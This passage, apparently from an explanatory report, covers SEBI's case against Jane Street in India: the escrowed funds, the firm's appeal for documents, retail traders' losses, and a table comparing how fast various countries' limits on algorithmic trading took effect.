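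SEBI suggests that the trading may also explain part of small investors' losses, since its own study found that 93 percent of individual traders in futures and options lost money over three years. The study put their losses at more than 1.8 trillion rupees, about 37 times the sum that SEBI impounded. The study and the alleged trading cover periods that overlap only partly, but even if all the allegations are true, most of those losses had other causes.

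### Fifteen months without a verdict

By 14 July 2025, Jane Street had placed the money in an escrow account, which neither side can draw on freely. It did so without giving up its legal rights, according to SEBI's *Update on Interim Order Compliance by Jane Street* (2025). The trading ban ended within three weeks of the order, but the firm did not resume trading in India that summer, according to Republic Business' *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025).

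In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for documents it says it needs for its defence. It cites two reviews from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, that reportedly found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options. SEBI still opened a third inquiry, which Jane Street's lawyer blames on a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. The firm concedes that the two reviews covered only 16 and 17 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined.

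SEBI's lawyers reply that the regulator has to share only the evidence behind its order, and that the names of the firm's trading partners are irrelevant because nobody alleges collusion. The tribunal finished hearing arguments in October 2026. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* gave a date for the ruling, but Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reported that the tribunal had reserved its decision for a later date. The ruling will decide only which documents SEBI must share. SEBI's investigation continues, and the money remains in escrow.

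### How quickly the limits worked

| Government | Main limit | Time to take effect | Firms' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Licences and labels for algorithmic orders | Six to nine months to apply for a licence | Got licences and kept racing |
| European Union | Tested programs, kill functions, limits on orders per trade | More than three and a half years after the law passed | Complied and kept racing |
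| China | Servers out of exchanges' data centres | Six to fifteen weeks at the Shanghai Futures Exchange | Rented space nearby |
| India | Trading ban and impounded profits | At once | Paid, appealed and stayed away |

The Indian order worked fastest, but it came 15 months after SEBI began looking into Jane Street in April 2024. SEBI acted after press reports that the firm had sued a rival, accusing it of using its Indian trading strategy. In the financial year that ended in March 2025, while SEBI was investigating, the trading gains of Jane Street's Indian unit rose nearly sixfold to 47 billion rupees, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026).

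India had also tried general rules. It does not let foreign funds buy and sell the same shares within a day, but Jane Street set up an Indian company in 2020 that could. From November 2024 SEBI allowed each exchange to offer weekly options on only one index, and the National Stock Exchange dropped its weekly options on Bank Nifty. In February 2025 the exchange warned Jane Street against large positions of this kind. The last three days on SEBI's list are in May 2025, and all involve options on the Nifty, which kept its weekly options.

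If the ban kept Jane Street out of India for long, it cost the firm more than the impounded money. Its gains there had averaged about $1.9 billion a year, but that was less than a tenth of its worldwide revenue in 2024. Its speed and capital gave it no right to trade in India, and an order signed by one SEBI board member stopped it. He left the regulator that October, before the investigation was finished.
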